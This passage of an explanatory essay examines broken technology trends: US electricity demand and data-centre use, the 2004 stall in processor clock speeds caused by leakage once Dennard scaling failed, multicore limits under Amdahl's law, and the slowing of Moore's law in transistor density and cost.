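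Total demand then stopped growing. Output was flat from about 2005, and forecasters were slow to accept this too. According to Utility Dive, a trade news site, the Rocky Mountain Institute found that utilities overestimated demand by about one percentage point for each year they looked ahead, or 10% over a decade. Forecasters eventually began to extrapolate the flat trend instead. NERC's growth forecasts fell to their lowest on record, 0.99% a year for the summer peak and 0.92% for the winter peak, and Utility Dive reports that NERC expected growth rates to keep declining.

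Electricity use by data centres, the buildings that house internet and AI servers, had followed a similar course. It nearly doubled between 2000 and 2005, and in 2007 the Environmental Protection Agency warned that it could nearly double again by 2011. It grew far more slowly because operators ran several jobs on each server instead of leaving machines idle, and used less power for cooling. An ordinary data centre in 2007 used about one watt on cooling and other overheads for every watt that reached its computers, while the best ones now use about a tenth of a watt. Data centres used 70 billion kilowatt-hours in 2014, and Berkeley researchers expected them to use about 73 billion in 2020.

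That flat trend broke as well. Once overheads are down to a tenth of a watt per watt of computing, there is little left to save on them, and the processors that train and run AI models draw much more power than ordinary servers. The laboratory estimated in 2024 that data centres had used 176 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of American electricity, and projected that they would use 325 to 580 billion in 2028. That is growth of 13% to 27% a year, which on its own would add 0.7 to 2 percentage points to the annual growth in national demand.

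The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* credits data centres and factories returning to the United States with ending two decades of flat electricity demand. Mills now runs that think tank. His general idea that computing would need a lot of power looks better than it did in 2005, but he was wrong about the amount and the date, and a utility has to know both before it builds anything.

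So far the revival in demand growth is modest by historical standards. In *How unprecedented is power demand growth in the United States?*, Ritchie notes that the official growth projections for both 2025 and 2026 were below 3%. She uses a rate of 3.5% for the 2030s and thinks the average for the 2020s will probably not exceed 3%. Growth of 3.5% a year is a clear change from zero, but it is half the old rate and doubles demand in twenty years instead of ten.

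As in the 1970s, utilities must judge whether the trend in electricity demand has broken, this time after years of little growth. Developers often ask several utilities to connect the same data centre, so the total requested exceeds what will be built. If utilities plan for every request, they may overbuild as they did in the nuclear era, but if they assume demand will stay flat, customers may have to wait for power, including the companies that train AI models.

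American electricity use began growing at 7% a year around 1920. In 1962, the Atomic Energy Commission projected that rapid growth would continue to 2000, and in 1972 the Interior Department projected the same for total energy. The trend broke in 1973. It had depended on larger and more efficient power plants making electricity cheaper every year, which they had stopped doing by the end of the 1960s.

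## Processor clock speed

Processors got faster because their parts got smaller. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, ran at 0.74 megahertz (MHz), or 740,000 cycles a second. By November 2004 the fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 gigahertz (GHz), about 5,000 times as fast. Over those 33 years clock speed doubled every 2.7 years on average.

A processor's clock circuit sends out regular electrical pulses, and at each pulse the processor stores the results that its transistors have just computed. A clock cycle is the time between two pulses. The Pentium 4 that Intel shipped in January 2002 ran at 2.2 GHz, or 2.2 billion cycles a second. Each cycle has to last long enough for the slowest signal to arrive and settle, or the processor stores a wrong value. To speed up the clock, engineers must make transistors switch faster or reduce the work done in each cycle.

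In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001), the Intel executive Patrick Gelsinger reported that clock speed had risen 50-fold in ten years, with a gain of about 13-fold from better manufacturing multiplied by a fourfold gain from design. Designers raised clock speed by splitting the processing of each instruction into more, shorter stages. The first Pentium 4 had 20 stages and the 2004 version had 31. But a processor has to predict which instructions come next, and when it predicts wrongly it discards the instructions in progress, which wastes more work when there are more stages. Clock speed could therefore rise a good deal faster than the rate at which the processor did useful work.

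### Dennard scaling

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out how shrinking a transistor affects it. A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on one terminal, the gate, lets current flow between two others. Engineers can shrink it by dividing its length, its width, the thickness of its insulation and all its voltages by the same factor $\kappa$, and adjusting the chemistry of the silicon to match. The electric field, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same, and the smaller transistor behaves like the larger one. The current through it falls by a factor of $\kappa$.

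The gate stores charge in proportion to its capacitance $C$, which depends on area divided by insulation thickness:

$$C \to \frac{1/\kappa^2}{1/\kappa} = \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

The switching delay is the charge that has to move, $CV$, divided by the current $I$:

$$\text{delay} = \frac{CV}{I} \to \frac{(1/\kappa)(1/\kappa)}{1/\kappa} = \frac{1}{\kappa}$$

Each transistor's power, $VI$, and its area both fall by a factor of $\kappa^2$, so the power per unit of chip area does not change. With $\kappa = 1.4$, a typical step between chip generations, twice as many transistors fit in the same area and run 40% faster without producing any more heat.

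The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor numbers could not have kept doubling for decades without these properties, because the chips would eventually have melted. The National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) understates their importance by calling them "very convenient".

In the 1990s, however, chipmakers departed from Dennard's rule by cutting voltages more slowly than dimensions, which made transistors both faster and hotter than the rule predicted. Gelsinger's figures imply that chips doubled in area over a decade, so under the rule their power should also have doubled. Intel's 486 processor of 1989 used about 5 watts. By 2002, according to IT World Canada, Gelsinger put desktop processors at 75 to 100 watts, close to the most an affordable fan could cool. Some of the growth in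 clock speed had come from raising power towards this limit, which the industry could do only once.

### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when its gate reaches the threshold voltage. Below that, the current should be zero, but a few electrons always have enough thermal energy to get across. This leakage depends on the threshold voltage $V_T$ as

$$I_{\text{off}} \propto 10^{-V_T/S}, \qquad S \geq \frac{k_B T}{q}\ln 10 \approx 60 \text{ millivolts at room temperature}$$

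where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, $T$ the absolute temperature and $q$ the charge of an electron. In real, warm chips $S$ is nearer 100 millivolts. Every time engineers lower the threshold by that amount, leakage rises tenfold. The minimum value of $S$ depends on temperature and not on the size of the transistor, so shrinking does nothing to improve it.

For years, lowering the threshold voltage added little to a chip's power use because leakage started so low. If leakage accounts for 0.01% of a chip's power, lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts raises it to 0.1% of the original power. Two more cuts of the same size raise it to 10%, and a fourth raises it to as much power as the whole chip originally used. The rise is as abrupt as in Bartlett's example of bacteria filling a bottle.

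Engineers could not avoid this by lowering only the supply voltage, because transistors switch more slowly as it approaches the threshold voltage. Supply voltages fell from 5 volts in the 1980s to about 1.3 volts in the early 2000s, and are still around 1 volt.

The power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to $CV^2f$, where $f$ is the clock frequency. The table compares shrinking a transistor by a factor of $\kappa$ under Dennard's rule with the same shrink at constant voltage, ignoring leakage. The numbers in brackets are for $\kappa = 1.4$.

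| Quantity | Voltage falls by κ | Voltage stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | κ² (2.0) | κ² (2.0) |
| Clock frequency | κ (1.4) | κ (1.4) |
| Energy per switch | 1/κ³ (0.36) | 1/κ (0.71) |
| Power per transistor | 1/κ² (0.51) | 1 (1.0) |
| Power per unit area | 1 (1.0) | κ² (2.0) |

At constant voltage, heat per unit area doubles with each chip generation. It still rises by 40% if designers hold the clock frequency steady, unless they leave part of the chip idle.

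A second leak made things worse. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall* reports that by 2004 crucial parts of transistors were only five or six atoms thick, so thin that current escaped even when the transistor was off. In 2007, Intel largely stopped current from leaking through the gate insulation by using a thicker layer of a different material, but the 60-millivolt limit remained.

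### Ten gigahertz, or thirty

Intel made its boldest forecasts in the four years before the trend broke. In July 2000 it expected processors to reach 10 GHz in 2011, according to the French news item *Le processeur 10 Ghz ... n'est pas pour tout de suite* (2000). The anonymous writer complained that this was too slow. The fastest chips then ran at about 1 GHz, and the writer assumed that speeds would double every 18 months, which would give about 160 GHz by 2011.

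Intel soon became more optimistic. *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race* (Bekker, 2000) reported that the company planned 10 GHz chips within five to ten years, running at less than one volt. In February 2001 Gelsinger predicted 20 to 30 GHz for 2010. That August his colleague Paul Otellini told developers that the Pentium 4 design would reach 10 GHz over its lifetime (*Keynote Transcript*, 2001). Intel had launched a 2 GHz Pentium 4 the day before, and it showed one running at 3.5 GHz on stage.

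John Markoff's New York Times article *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing* (2002) described part of an Intel processor that had run at 10 GHz at room temperature. A month later, Intel executive Pat Gelsinger forecast that the typical desktop would run at 30 GHz in 2010, according to Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002). Later that year, in Tokyo, he halved the forecast to 15 GHz.

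Intel had a commercial reason for optimism, since it sold processors largely by their clock speed. A better test is the industry's joint forecast, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which experts from companies, laboratories and universities compiled about every two years. The table compares the 1999 forecasts, as reported by Design & Reuse, and the 2001 forecasts, from a presentation by Kahng (2002), with the fastest Pentium 4 on sale at the end of each year.

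| Year | 1999 roadmap (GHz) | 2001 roadmap (GHz) | Fastest Pentium 4 (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 2002 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 2003 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 2004 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 2005 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

The older forecast was more accurate for 2005. The 2001 roadmap projected 6.7 GHz for 2007, four times its figure for 2001, or a doubling every three years. The experts had therefore allowed for slower growth than the two-year doubling of the 1990s, but not for growth to stop.

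### The cancelled Pentiums

The trend stopped in 2004. On 7 May, Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported that Intel had dropped Tejas, the next Pentium 4, and a related server chip called Jayhawk. An Intel spokeswoman called it "a matter of reprioritizing our resources" towards chips with two processors, or cores, on one piece of silicon. eWeek quotes a spokesman as saying that faster progress on those chips had made Tejas and Jayhawk unnecessary. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* attributes the decision to power problems in Intel's newest manufacturing process. Markoff's report, quoted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004), supports this, stating that Intel had publicly admitted that it had hit a "thermal wall".

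In October Intel also gave up on a 4 GHz Pentium 4. Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* notes that Intel had promised the chip for the end of 2004 and already postponed it once. The chip would have been only about 5% faster than the 3.8 GHz one Intel sold instead. An analyst in CDRinfo's *Intel kills plans for 4GHz Pentium* thought that testing it would cost far more than it could earn, because Intel would sell only a few thousand before the dual-core chips arrived.

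Clock speeds have risen slowly since. A 2024 Intel desktop chip, the Core i9-14900KS, reaches 6.2 GHz in short bursts, 63% more than the Pentium 4 from twenty years earlier. Its guaranteed base speed is 3.2 GHz. If speeds had doubled every two years from the 2 GHz of August 2001, they would now be above 11,000 GHz. At that clock speed, light travels less than 0.03 millimetres per cycle, so signals could not cross the chip in time. As with aircraft, another physical limit would eventually have ended the trend if leakage had not ended it first.

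### A limit that everyone knew about

Dennard and his colleagues had identified the problem in 1974. They pointed out that the way a transistor turns off below its threshold does not scale, which would matter for circuits that need low leakage. They also showed that wires do not get faster as they shrink, because thinner wires have more resistance. The Computer History Museum's *1974* lists a 1972 paper by Hoeneisen and Mead on the fundamental limits of the technology.

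More recent warnings came from ITRS, which marked in red the requirements in its tables that nobody yet knew how to meet. In 1999 it described a "Red Brick Wall" of these requirements that could block further shrinking by 2005, and in 2001 it moved the date up to 2003, according to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a study of the roadmaps. Clock speed did stall close to the predicted date, but transistors kept shrinking and their number per chip kept growing.

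Gelsinger's paper is the oddest case because it contains both a warning about power and a forecast of much higher clock speeds. He calculated that if transistor counts and frequencies kept doubling every two years while voltage fell only slightly, chips would soon need "prohibitively large" amounts of power, and concluded that business as usual would not work. Yet in his summary he predicted chips with a billion transistors running at 20 to 30 GHz.

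The power formula gives a rough idea of what that would have required. Intel's Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million transistors, ran at 1.5 GHz on 1.7 volts and used about 55 watts. A billion transistors is 24 times as many, 20 GHz is 13 times as fast, and features a fifth of the size would have about a fifth of the capacitance:

$$55 \times 24 \times 13 \times \tfrac{1}{5} \approx 3{,}400 \text{ watts}$$

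To bring this down to 100 watts, engineers would have to cut the voltage by a factor of $\sqrt{34}$, to about 0.3 volts, which is around the threshold voltage, where transistors barely switch. Memory uses less power than logic, so the true power might be a few times lower, but still far too high. Gelsinger was right about the number of transistors. Intel sold a desktop chip with more than a billion in 2010, but it ran at 3.3 GHz.

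The ITRS took even longer to adjust. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001) charts how a "power gap" would affect what designers could put on a chip. Yet until 2007, the same experts left the maximum power a chip can dissipate off their list of reasons why clock frequency would stop doubling with each generation, an omission the study of the roadmaps finds "very puzzling". Their 2005 edition, published a year after Tejas was cancelled, still had frequency growing 17% a year until 2022, which would have multiplied it almost fifteenfold. The 2007 edition was much more pessimistic, and by 2011 they had cut the forecast to 4% a year. Ascher had found the same assumption drag in older forecasts.

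The study's explanation is that people in the industry knew about the limits long before they became critical, but did not know whether somebody would find a way round them. They had good reason to think somebody would. Clock speeds had flattened once before, in the mid-1980s, and picked up when chipmakers moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that draws current mainly when it switches. In 1989 Intel had forecast a speed of 250 MHz for 2000, a sixth of what it actually reached. Markoff reported that engineers had already shrunk one crucial dimension to 90 nanometres, when the previous roadmap had expected 140 at best.

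An engineer who warned of limits throughout the 1990s would have been wrong most of the time. But CMOS had worked for years before the industry needed it, whereas in 2001 nobody was close to mass-producing a transistor that turned off more sharply than 60 millivolts per tenfold change in current. Design & Reuse's *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors* describes "sleep transistors" that would cut leakage at least tenfold but total power by only 10% to 20%, while constant voltage threatened to double the heat with each generation. The limit and its approximate date were therefore foreseeable, and the forecasters were relying on an invention without saying so.

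### Several cores and Amdahl's law

Gelsinger had also described what would replace rising clock speeds, which was putting more cores on a chip. An Intel colleague, Fred Pollack, had observed that a processor's performance grows only with the square root of its area, so doubling the size of one core makes it about 1.4 times as fast. Using the extra area for a second core instead allows up to twice as much work. Cutting both frequency and voltage by 20% reduces each core's power to $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$ of what it was, so two such cores use about as much power as one did and do up to 1.6 times the work.

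Intel and its rival AMD began selling dual-core desktop processors in 2005, and desktop chips with 24 cores are now common. But the gain depends on the software. Until 2004 old programs ran faster on each new processor without any changes. A second core is useful only if programmers can divide the work, and the computer designer Gene Amdahl had argued in 1967 that some of it always has to happen in sequence. If $s$ is the share of the running time that nobody can divide, $n$ cores speed the program up by

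$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{s + \dfrac{1-s}{n}}$$

Take a program that needs 100 seconds on one core, 10 of them for work that has to happen in order. Two cores finish it in $10 + 90/2 = 55$ seconds, which is 1.8 times as fast. With 8 cores it takes 21.25 seconds, a speedup of 4.7, and with 64 cores 11.4 seconds, a speedup of 8.8. No number of cores can make it ten times as fast. Six doublings of clock speed would have made it 64 times as fast, provided the memory kept up. (It had not been keeping up. Gelsinger noted that while the processor waited for one item from main memory it could have carried out hundreds of instructions.)

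The computer scientist John Gustafson objected that people with more cores usually take on bigger problems. Suppose a program spends 10 seconds on work that can't be divided, and 64 cores then spend 90 seconds on 64 times as much divisible work as one core could do in that time. They finish in 100 seconds what would take one core 5,770 seconds, a speedup of nearly 58. Amdahl's law describes how long a fixed task takes, while Gustafson's describes how much work can be done in a fixed time. Rendering images and searching millions of web pages fit Gustafson's assumption well. Many everyday programs fit Amdahl's, and their speed gains since 2004 have been disappointing.

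Specialised chips are the other replacement for rising clock speeds. A general-purpose processor spends most of its energy fetching and organising instructions, and a circuit that performs only one kind of calculation can avoid much of that. Soft Machines' *Moore’s Law, past and future* estimates that computing power grew 50% a year from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, and that software improvements and specialised designs, such as the graphics processors now used for AI, have partly made up for the slowdown since. It also raises the possibility that these gains will diminish, which seems likely for any single task because designers can remove the overhead of general-purpose computing only once.

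### Koomey's law

Jonathan Koomey found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years in data from 1946 to 2009, a trend now known as Koomey's law. The trend began with vacuum tubes, so it is older than the microprocessor and does not depend on any one kind of switch.

This trend slowed too. Koomey later put the doubling time since 2000 at about 2.6 years, which lowers the improvement in efficiency per decade from about 80-fold to about 14-fold. The reason is in the table of scaling rules. Energy per switch falls by a factor of 2.7 with each generation under Dennard scaling, but by only 1.4 at constant voltage. If a generation takes two years, efficiency would double every 1.4 years under Dennard scaling and every 4.1 years at constant voltage. The actual slowdown was milder, probably because designers found other ways to save energy, such as switching off idle parts of the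 chip. Intel was already doing this in a laptop processor that Otellini presented in the same 2001 speech as his 10 GHz forecast.

In principle, circuits could still become much more energy-efficient. Soft Machines notes that today's circuits use several orders of magnitude more energy per operation than the theoretical minimum.

Processor clock speeds began rising in 1971 and doubled about every two years in the 1990s. In 2000 Intel forecast speeds of 10 GHz, and in 2001 and 2002 it forecast as much as 30 GHz. The trend broke in 2004. It had depended on engineers lowering the voltage each time they shrank the transistor, and they could no longer do so without the transistors leaking too much current.

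## Transistor counts and the price of computing

The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years after clock speeds stalled in 2004. People call this trend Moore's law, after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. They also use the name for trends in chip density, the cost of a transistor and the price of computing. These trends have slowed at different times, so whether Moore's law has broken depends on which one people mean.

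### Sixty-five thousand components

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, was mainly arguing about cost. An integrated circuit combines transistors, resistors and other components on one piece of silicon. A simple chip cost about the same to make and package however many components it held, so adding more made each of them cheaper. But a larger circuit was also more likely to contain a defect that ruined it. Suppose that a chip costs $C$ to make and that the share of working chips falls exponentially with the number of components $n$. The cost per working component is then

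$$c(n) = \frac{C}{n\,e^{-n/n_0}}$$

which is lowest at $n = n_0$. Moore thought that the cheapest circuits of 1965 had 50 components. With $n_0 = 50$, a chip with 10 components costs 2.2 times as much per component as the cheapest one, and a chip with 200 costs five times as much. As manufacturers reduced the number of defects, the best size rose and the cost per component fell.

According to the Computer History Museum, Moore drew his trend line through five points from 1959 to 1964. The number of components per circuit had doubled every year, and another ten years of doubling would bring it to 65,000 in 1975. He thought this would require only engineering, not fundamental research. His cost estimates supported a slower pace. The circuit size with the lowest cost per component grew from about 10 components in 1962 to about 50 in 1965, and at that rate it would have reached only about 11,000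 by 1975.

In 1975 Intel was preparing a memory chip with some 32,000 components, half as many as Moore had forecast. That is close for a thousandfold extrapolation, because each doubling took about 13 months instead of 12. But Moore's forecast was for the chip with the lowest cost per component, and Intel's memory chip was the most complex one. Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish technology researcher, notes in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that Intel stopped making the chip after a few months. Intel's 8080 processor, from about the same time, had 4,500 transistors.

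### Why doubling slowed to two years

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth since 1959 into three factors:

$$20 \times 32 \times 100 \approx 65{,}000$$

Chips had become 20 times larger, and finer lines had made them 32 times denser. Moore attributed the remaining factor of 100 to "cleverness", meaning that designers had found ways to use the empty silicon between components. They could not do this for much longer, because Intel's new memory chip, a charge-coupled device (CCD), already packed its storage cells side by side with almost nothing between them. Moore thought cleverness might add another factor of four at most.

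Without it, the number of components would have grown 640-fold in 16 years, a doubling every 1.7 years. Moore rounded this to two years and expected growth to slow to that pace by 1980.

Moore correctly predicted the slower pace but not when it would start. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), he explained that he had expected yearly doubling to continue for a while because he knew Intel was developing two larger CCD memories. Engineers then discovered that alpha particles from the packaging could erase stored data. CCDs were especially sensitive to them, so Intel never sold the larger chips, and growth slowed immediately. Moore's forecast would have been more accurate if he had relied on his calculation without adjusting it for Intel's plans.

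The popular figure of 18 months came from an Intel colleague who combined the two-year doubling with rising clock speeds. Tuomi quotes Moore as saying, "I never said 18 months." Over a decade, doubling every year multiplies a quantity by 1,024, doubling every 18 months by about 100, and doubling every two years by 32.

### What has slowed since

The trend in components per chip looks almost unbroken. Intel's first microprocessor had about 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, so the count doubled every two years. Nvidia, which designs most of the processors used for AI, says its 2026 Rubin processor has 336 billion, which continues that rate for another 26 years.

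However, Rubin is a package that joins two large pieces of silicon and some smaller ones. Each large piece is about as big as a chip-printing machine can expose at once. Nvidia's A100 of 2020 had 54 billion transistors on a single piece, and Rubin can have at most 168 billion on each of its large ones. Counted this way, doubling has taken at least 3.7 years since 2020. (Moore had suggested in 1965 that it might prove cheaper to build large systems from smaller parts in separate packages.)

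Growth in density, the number of transistors per unit area, has slowed more. In *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015), the chip-printing expert Chris Mack estimated that the area of a transistor had shrunk by about 25% a year over the previous decade, so density doubled every 2.4 years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, began mass-producing chips with its "2-nanometre" process in late 2025. TSMC says a typical mix of circuits is about 15% denser in this process than in the version of its 3-nanometre process that entered production two years earlier. At that rate, density would double about once a decade.

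The memory built into processors has been the hardest part to shrink. TSMC's standard memory cell took up 0.021 square micrometres in its 5-nanometre process of 2020 and the same area in the 3-nanometre version of 2023. The 2-nanometre process then made it somewhat smaller.

The cost of a transistor depends on density and on the cost of finished silicon. For decades the second hardly changed. Moore put it at about a billion dollars an acre. According to Mack, manufacturers held it there by raising the share of working chips from about 20% to between 80% and 90%, by using larger wafers (the discs of silicon from which they cut chips), and by buying machines that cost 100 times as much but worked 100 times as fast. Then printing became so difficult that the cost per area began to rise by 10% a year. The cost per transistor still fell, because

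$$1.10 \times 0.75 = 0.825$$

which is a drop of 17.5% a year instead of 25%. With density growing only 15% in two years, though, silicon that becomes 10% more expensive each year makes every transistor about 3% more expensive. The real increase may be larger. TSMC does not publish its prices, but press reports have put a 2-nanometre wafer at around $30,000 and a 3-nanometre one nearer $20,000. If they are right, a transistor costs about 30% more in the newer process, and customers are paying for lower power use and higher speed.

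### Prices, and the memory shortage

Tuomi argued that Moore's law could not end because it "never was valid". He found that transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled every 22 months in the 1970s, every 33 months after the 386 chip of the 1980s, and every 54 months across the early Pentium models. Transistor counts then jumped when Intel moved fast memory onto the processor chip. Two versions of one 1998 processor, released a few months apart, had 7.5 million and 19 million transistors.

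This shows that growth was irregular and that the 18-month version was badly wrong, since it gives about 1.5 billion transistors for 2000. The two-year version was much closer, giving 52 million when the Pentium 4 had 42 million. Transistor counts have followed the law at least as well since Tuomi wrote as they had before, although he thought it was becoming a more misleading guide to the future.

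He also rejected the claim that the price of computing halves every 18 months. Economists adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine twice as good at the same price counts as cheaper. The table shows how long prices took to halve, calculated from the annual price falls that Tuomi collected.

| Product | Period | Fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips | 1974–1979 | 41% | 16 months |
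| Memory chips | 1980–1985 | 37% | 18 months |
| Memory chips | 1986–1996 | 19% | 39 months |
| Microprocessors | 1985–1996 | 35% | 19 months |
| Desktop computers | 1976–1989 | 18% | 42 months |
| Desktop computers | 1989–1994 | 34% | 20 months |
| Desktop computers | 1994–1999 | 41% | 16 months |
| Personal computers, another index | 1995–2000 | 17% | 45 months |

Tuomi's own halving times are longer. He gives 24 months for desktop computers in the late 1990s, apparently because he treated a 41% annual fall in price as a 41% annual rise in computing per dollar. But a price that falls 41% a year halves in less than 16 months. With the halving times recalculated, his data support an 18-month halving time for some products and periods. They also show that two reasonable indexes can differ almost threefold for the same years, so nobody could have confirmed a steady trend in computer prices.

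For ordinary programs, computing per dollar has improved more slowly since clock speeds stalled, but graphics processors have done better. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that the calculations per second a dollar buys on a graphics processor doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021.

In late 2025 the market price of common memory chips more than doubled within a few months. The three companies that make most of them, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, had shifted production to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of chips that sit beside AI processors. This memory needs about three times as much silicon to hold the same amount of data. In December Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its own brand. The shortage has continued through 2026 because a new factory takes years to build.

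A doubling in price undoes more than three years of progress at the rate of the early 1990s, when prices fell 19% a year. The doubling is not yet a trend break, because memory has always gone through booms and gluts. In an interview that Tuomi quotes, Moore recalled that customers told Intel in 1983 they needed three times as much memory as it had thought it could make. The whole industry built factories, demand came to about a third of what customers had predicted, and prices collapsed. Intel cut a third of its workforce and stopped making memory. Buyers may be exaggerating their needs again, as developers do when they ask several utilities to connect the same data centre. Memory cells are also shrinking more slowly, which is better evidence of a lasting change because new factories will not reverse it.

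### Barriers that engineers got past

Manufacturers print a chip's pattern by shining light through a mask onto the wafer. Many forecasts of the end of Moore's law were forecasts about this step. In the late 1970s, chipmakers widely expected optical printing to become useless by the mid-1980s, and some spent heavily on replacing light with beams of electrons or X-rays. In 1995 Moore could not see conventional optics printing lines narrower than 0.18 micrometres, although he admitted that he and others had said the same about one micrometre.

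The width of the finest line that light can print is roughly

$$R = k_1\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $NA$ measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and $k_1$ depends on the mask and the light-sensitive coating. The shortest wavelength in prospect for production was 193 nanometres. With values typical of the time, $k_1 = 0.55$ and $NA = 0.6$, the formula gives 177 nanometres, almost exactly Moore's limit. Engineers then improved everything except the wavelength. They put water between the lens and the wafer, which raised $NA$ to 1.35, and with better masks they lowered $k_1$ to about 0.28. The same light could now print lines 40 nanometres wide, about 20 times as densely.

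| Date of forecast | Expected barrier | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | Optical printing fails by the mid-1980s | Printed a small area at a time through better lenses, with shorter wavelengths |
| 1995 | Conventional optics stop at 0.18 micrometres | Improved masks and lenses, then added water |
| 2001 | Most known techniques reach their limits in 10 to 15 years | Changed the gate insulation and stood transistors upright as fins |
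| 2015 | Cost per transistor may stop falling that year | Switched to extreme ultraviolet light |

The 2001 forecast comes from the industry roadmap that also overestimated clock speeds, and the one for 2015 is Mack's. Chipmakers were then exposing each layer two or more times to get finer lines, which made every wafer slower and more expensive to print. Extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, was supposed to solve this by 2004 but entered mass production only in 2019. Mack's forecast about cost may be the best of the four. Companies keep their costs secret and analysts disagree, but nobody claims that transistors are getting cheaper as fast as they once did.

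Engineers got around some barriers without removing them. Tuomi cites a calculation from 2000 that, if transistors kept shrinking at the same pace, each would have less than one electron to switch by 2020. Transistors never reached that point because manufacturers slowed the shrinking of the transistor itself and found other ways to pack more of them together. (Names such as "2-nanometre" no longer refer to any dimension on the chip.) As with Jevons's coal, growth soon uses up extra room. If the number of transistors doubles every two years, space for ten times as many lasts less than seven years.

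### Eighteen times as many researchers

Chip density grew steadily, but the research effort behind it rose rapidly. Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling density every two years took about 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as it had in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing the research spending of the main chip companies and their suppliers by the wage of skilled workers. Since density kept growing at about 35% a year, each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much in 2014 as in the early 1970s. At the 2014 level of productivity, a research staff the size of the one in the early 1970s would have needed 36 years for each doubling.

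The exact number is uncertain because companies spent some of this money on things other than density, and competitors probably duplicated one another's work. But an 18-fold increase over 43 years is 7% a year, more than twice as fast as the economy usually grows. A chart of transistor counts doesn't show this growth, so anyone who extrapolated from the chart was also assuming, usually without knowing it, that the research workforce would keep doubling every decade.

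Equipment costs rose even faster. In 1995, Moore recalled that a typical machine had cost $12,000 when Intel started in 1968, and he expected to pay $12 million within a couple of years. Chip factories already cost over $2 billion, and the most advanced ones now cost around $20 billion. Moore thought finance would limit progress at least as much as physics. Semiconductor sales had been about 0.1% of world output in 1986. If they kept growing at the same rate, they would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025 and 100% by the middle of the century. Moore said he would be surprised if they got much beyond 1%. In 2025 they were about $790 billion, or 0.7% of world output.

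This forecast was better than most of those based on physics because it identified a driver that had to slow down, though it didn't give a date. Sales grew more slowly than Moore's extrapolation, but density kept doubling for about two more decades as the surviving companies grew larger and concentrated their spending. More than twenty companies could make the most advanced chips at the start of the century, but only TSMC, Samsung and Intel can now.

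### A forecast that companies tried to meet

Mack calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, masks, chemicals and design software at the same time, and a supplier that is ready three years early earns nothing in the meantime. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that set out what each part of the process had to achieve and by when. If everyone expected a doubling in two years, they could all invest for that date, which made the doubling more likely.

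Chip companies could lose sales by trying to advance too quickly as well as by falling behind. Around 1980, many American companies developing 64-kilobit memory chips adopted techniques meant for the next generation, ran into problems and finished late. Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983, they had three-quarters of the world market for these chips.

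Tuomi disagrees that Moore's law drove progress. He argues that the industry survived because new products kept creating demand for its chips, first calculators, then personal computers, then the internet, while software kept needing more computing power. Without that demand, chipmakers could not have paid for their next factories, even with a roadmap. The two explanations are compatible, since coordinating on a shared schedule helps chipmakers only if customers buy their chips.

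A shared forecast can't overcome physical limits. The same companies met the roadmap's targets for transistor counts but missed those for clock speed, though they had strong incentives to meet both. Extreme ultraviolet printing arrived 15 years late, although the whole industry was waiting for it. The roadmap, whose last edition came out in 2016, probably made progress in density more regular, but it worked only while engineers had something feasible to coordinate on.

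### Kurzweil's chart of computing per dollar

The futurist Ray Kurzweil charted how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money buys, rather than transistor counts. His chart starts with a mechanical machine from the 1890 US census and continues through relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson has extended it to recent AI processors. Computing per dollar rises roughly $10^{19}$-fold over about 120 years, which is 63 doublings, or one every 1.9 years on average. The doublings come faster towards the end. The trend barely changes during the Great Depression and the world wars.

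Kurzweil and Jurvetson argue that the price of computing is the quantity to follow, because buyers want computing, not transistors. Like the chart of aircraft speed, their chart tracks the best results across a series of technologies, so the trend continues only if new technologies keep replacing old ones. It has lasted much longer than the aircraft trend did, which is some reason to take it seriously.

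In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) asked whether such charts were predictive models or a game of "connect-the-dots" with arbitrarily chosen milestones. Each point is meant to be the best machine of its day, but someone has to choose it, and thousands of machines that would fall below the line are left out. Recent versions follow graphics processors and then chips built for AI, and include nothing from Intel for over a decade.

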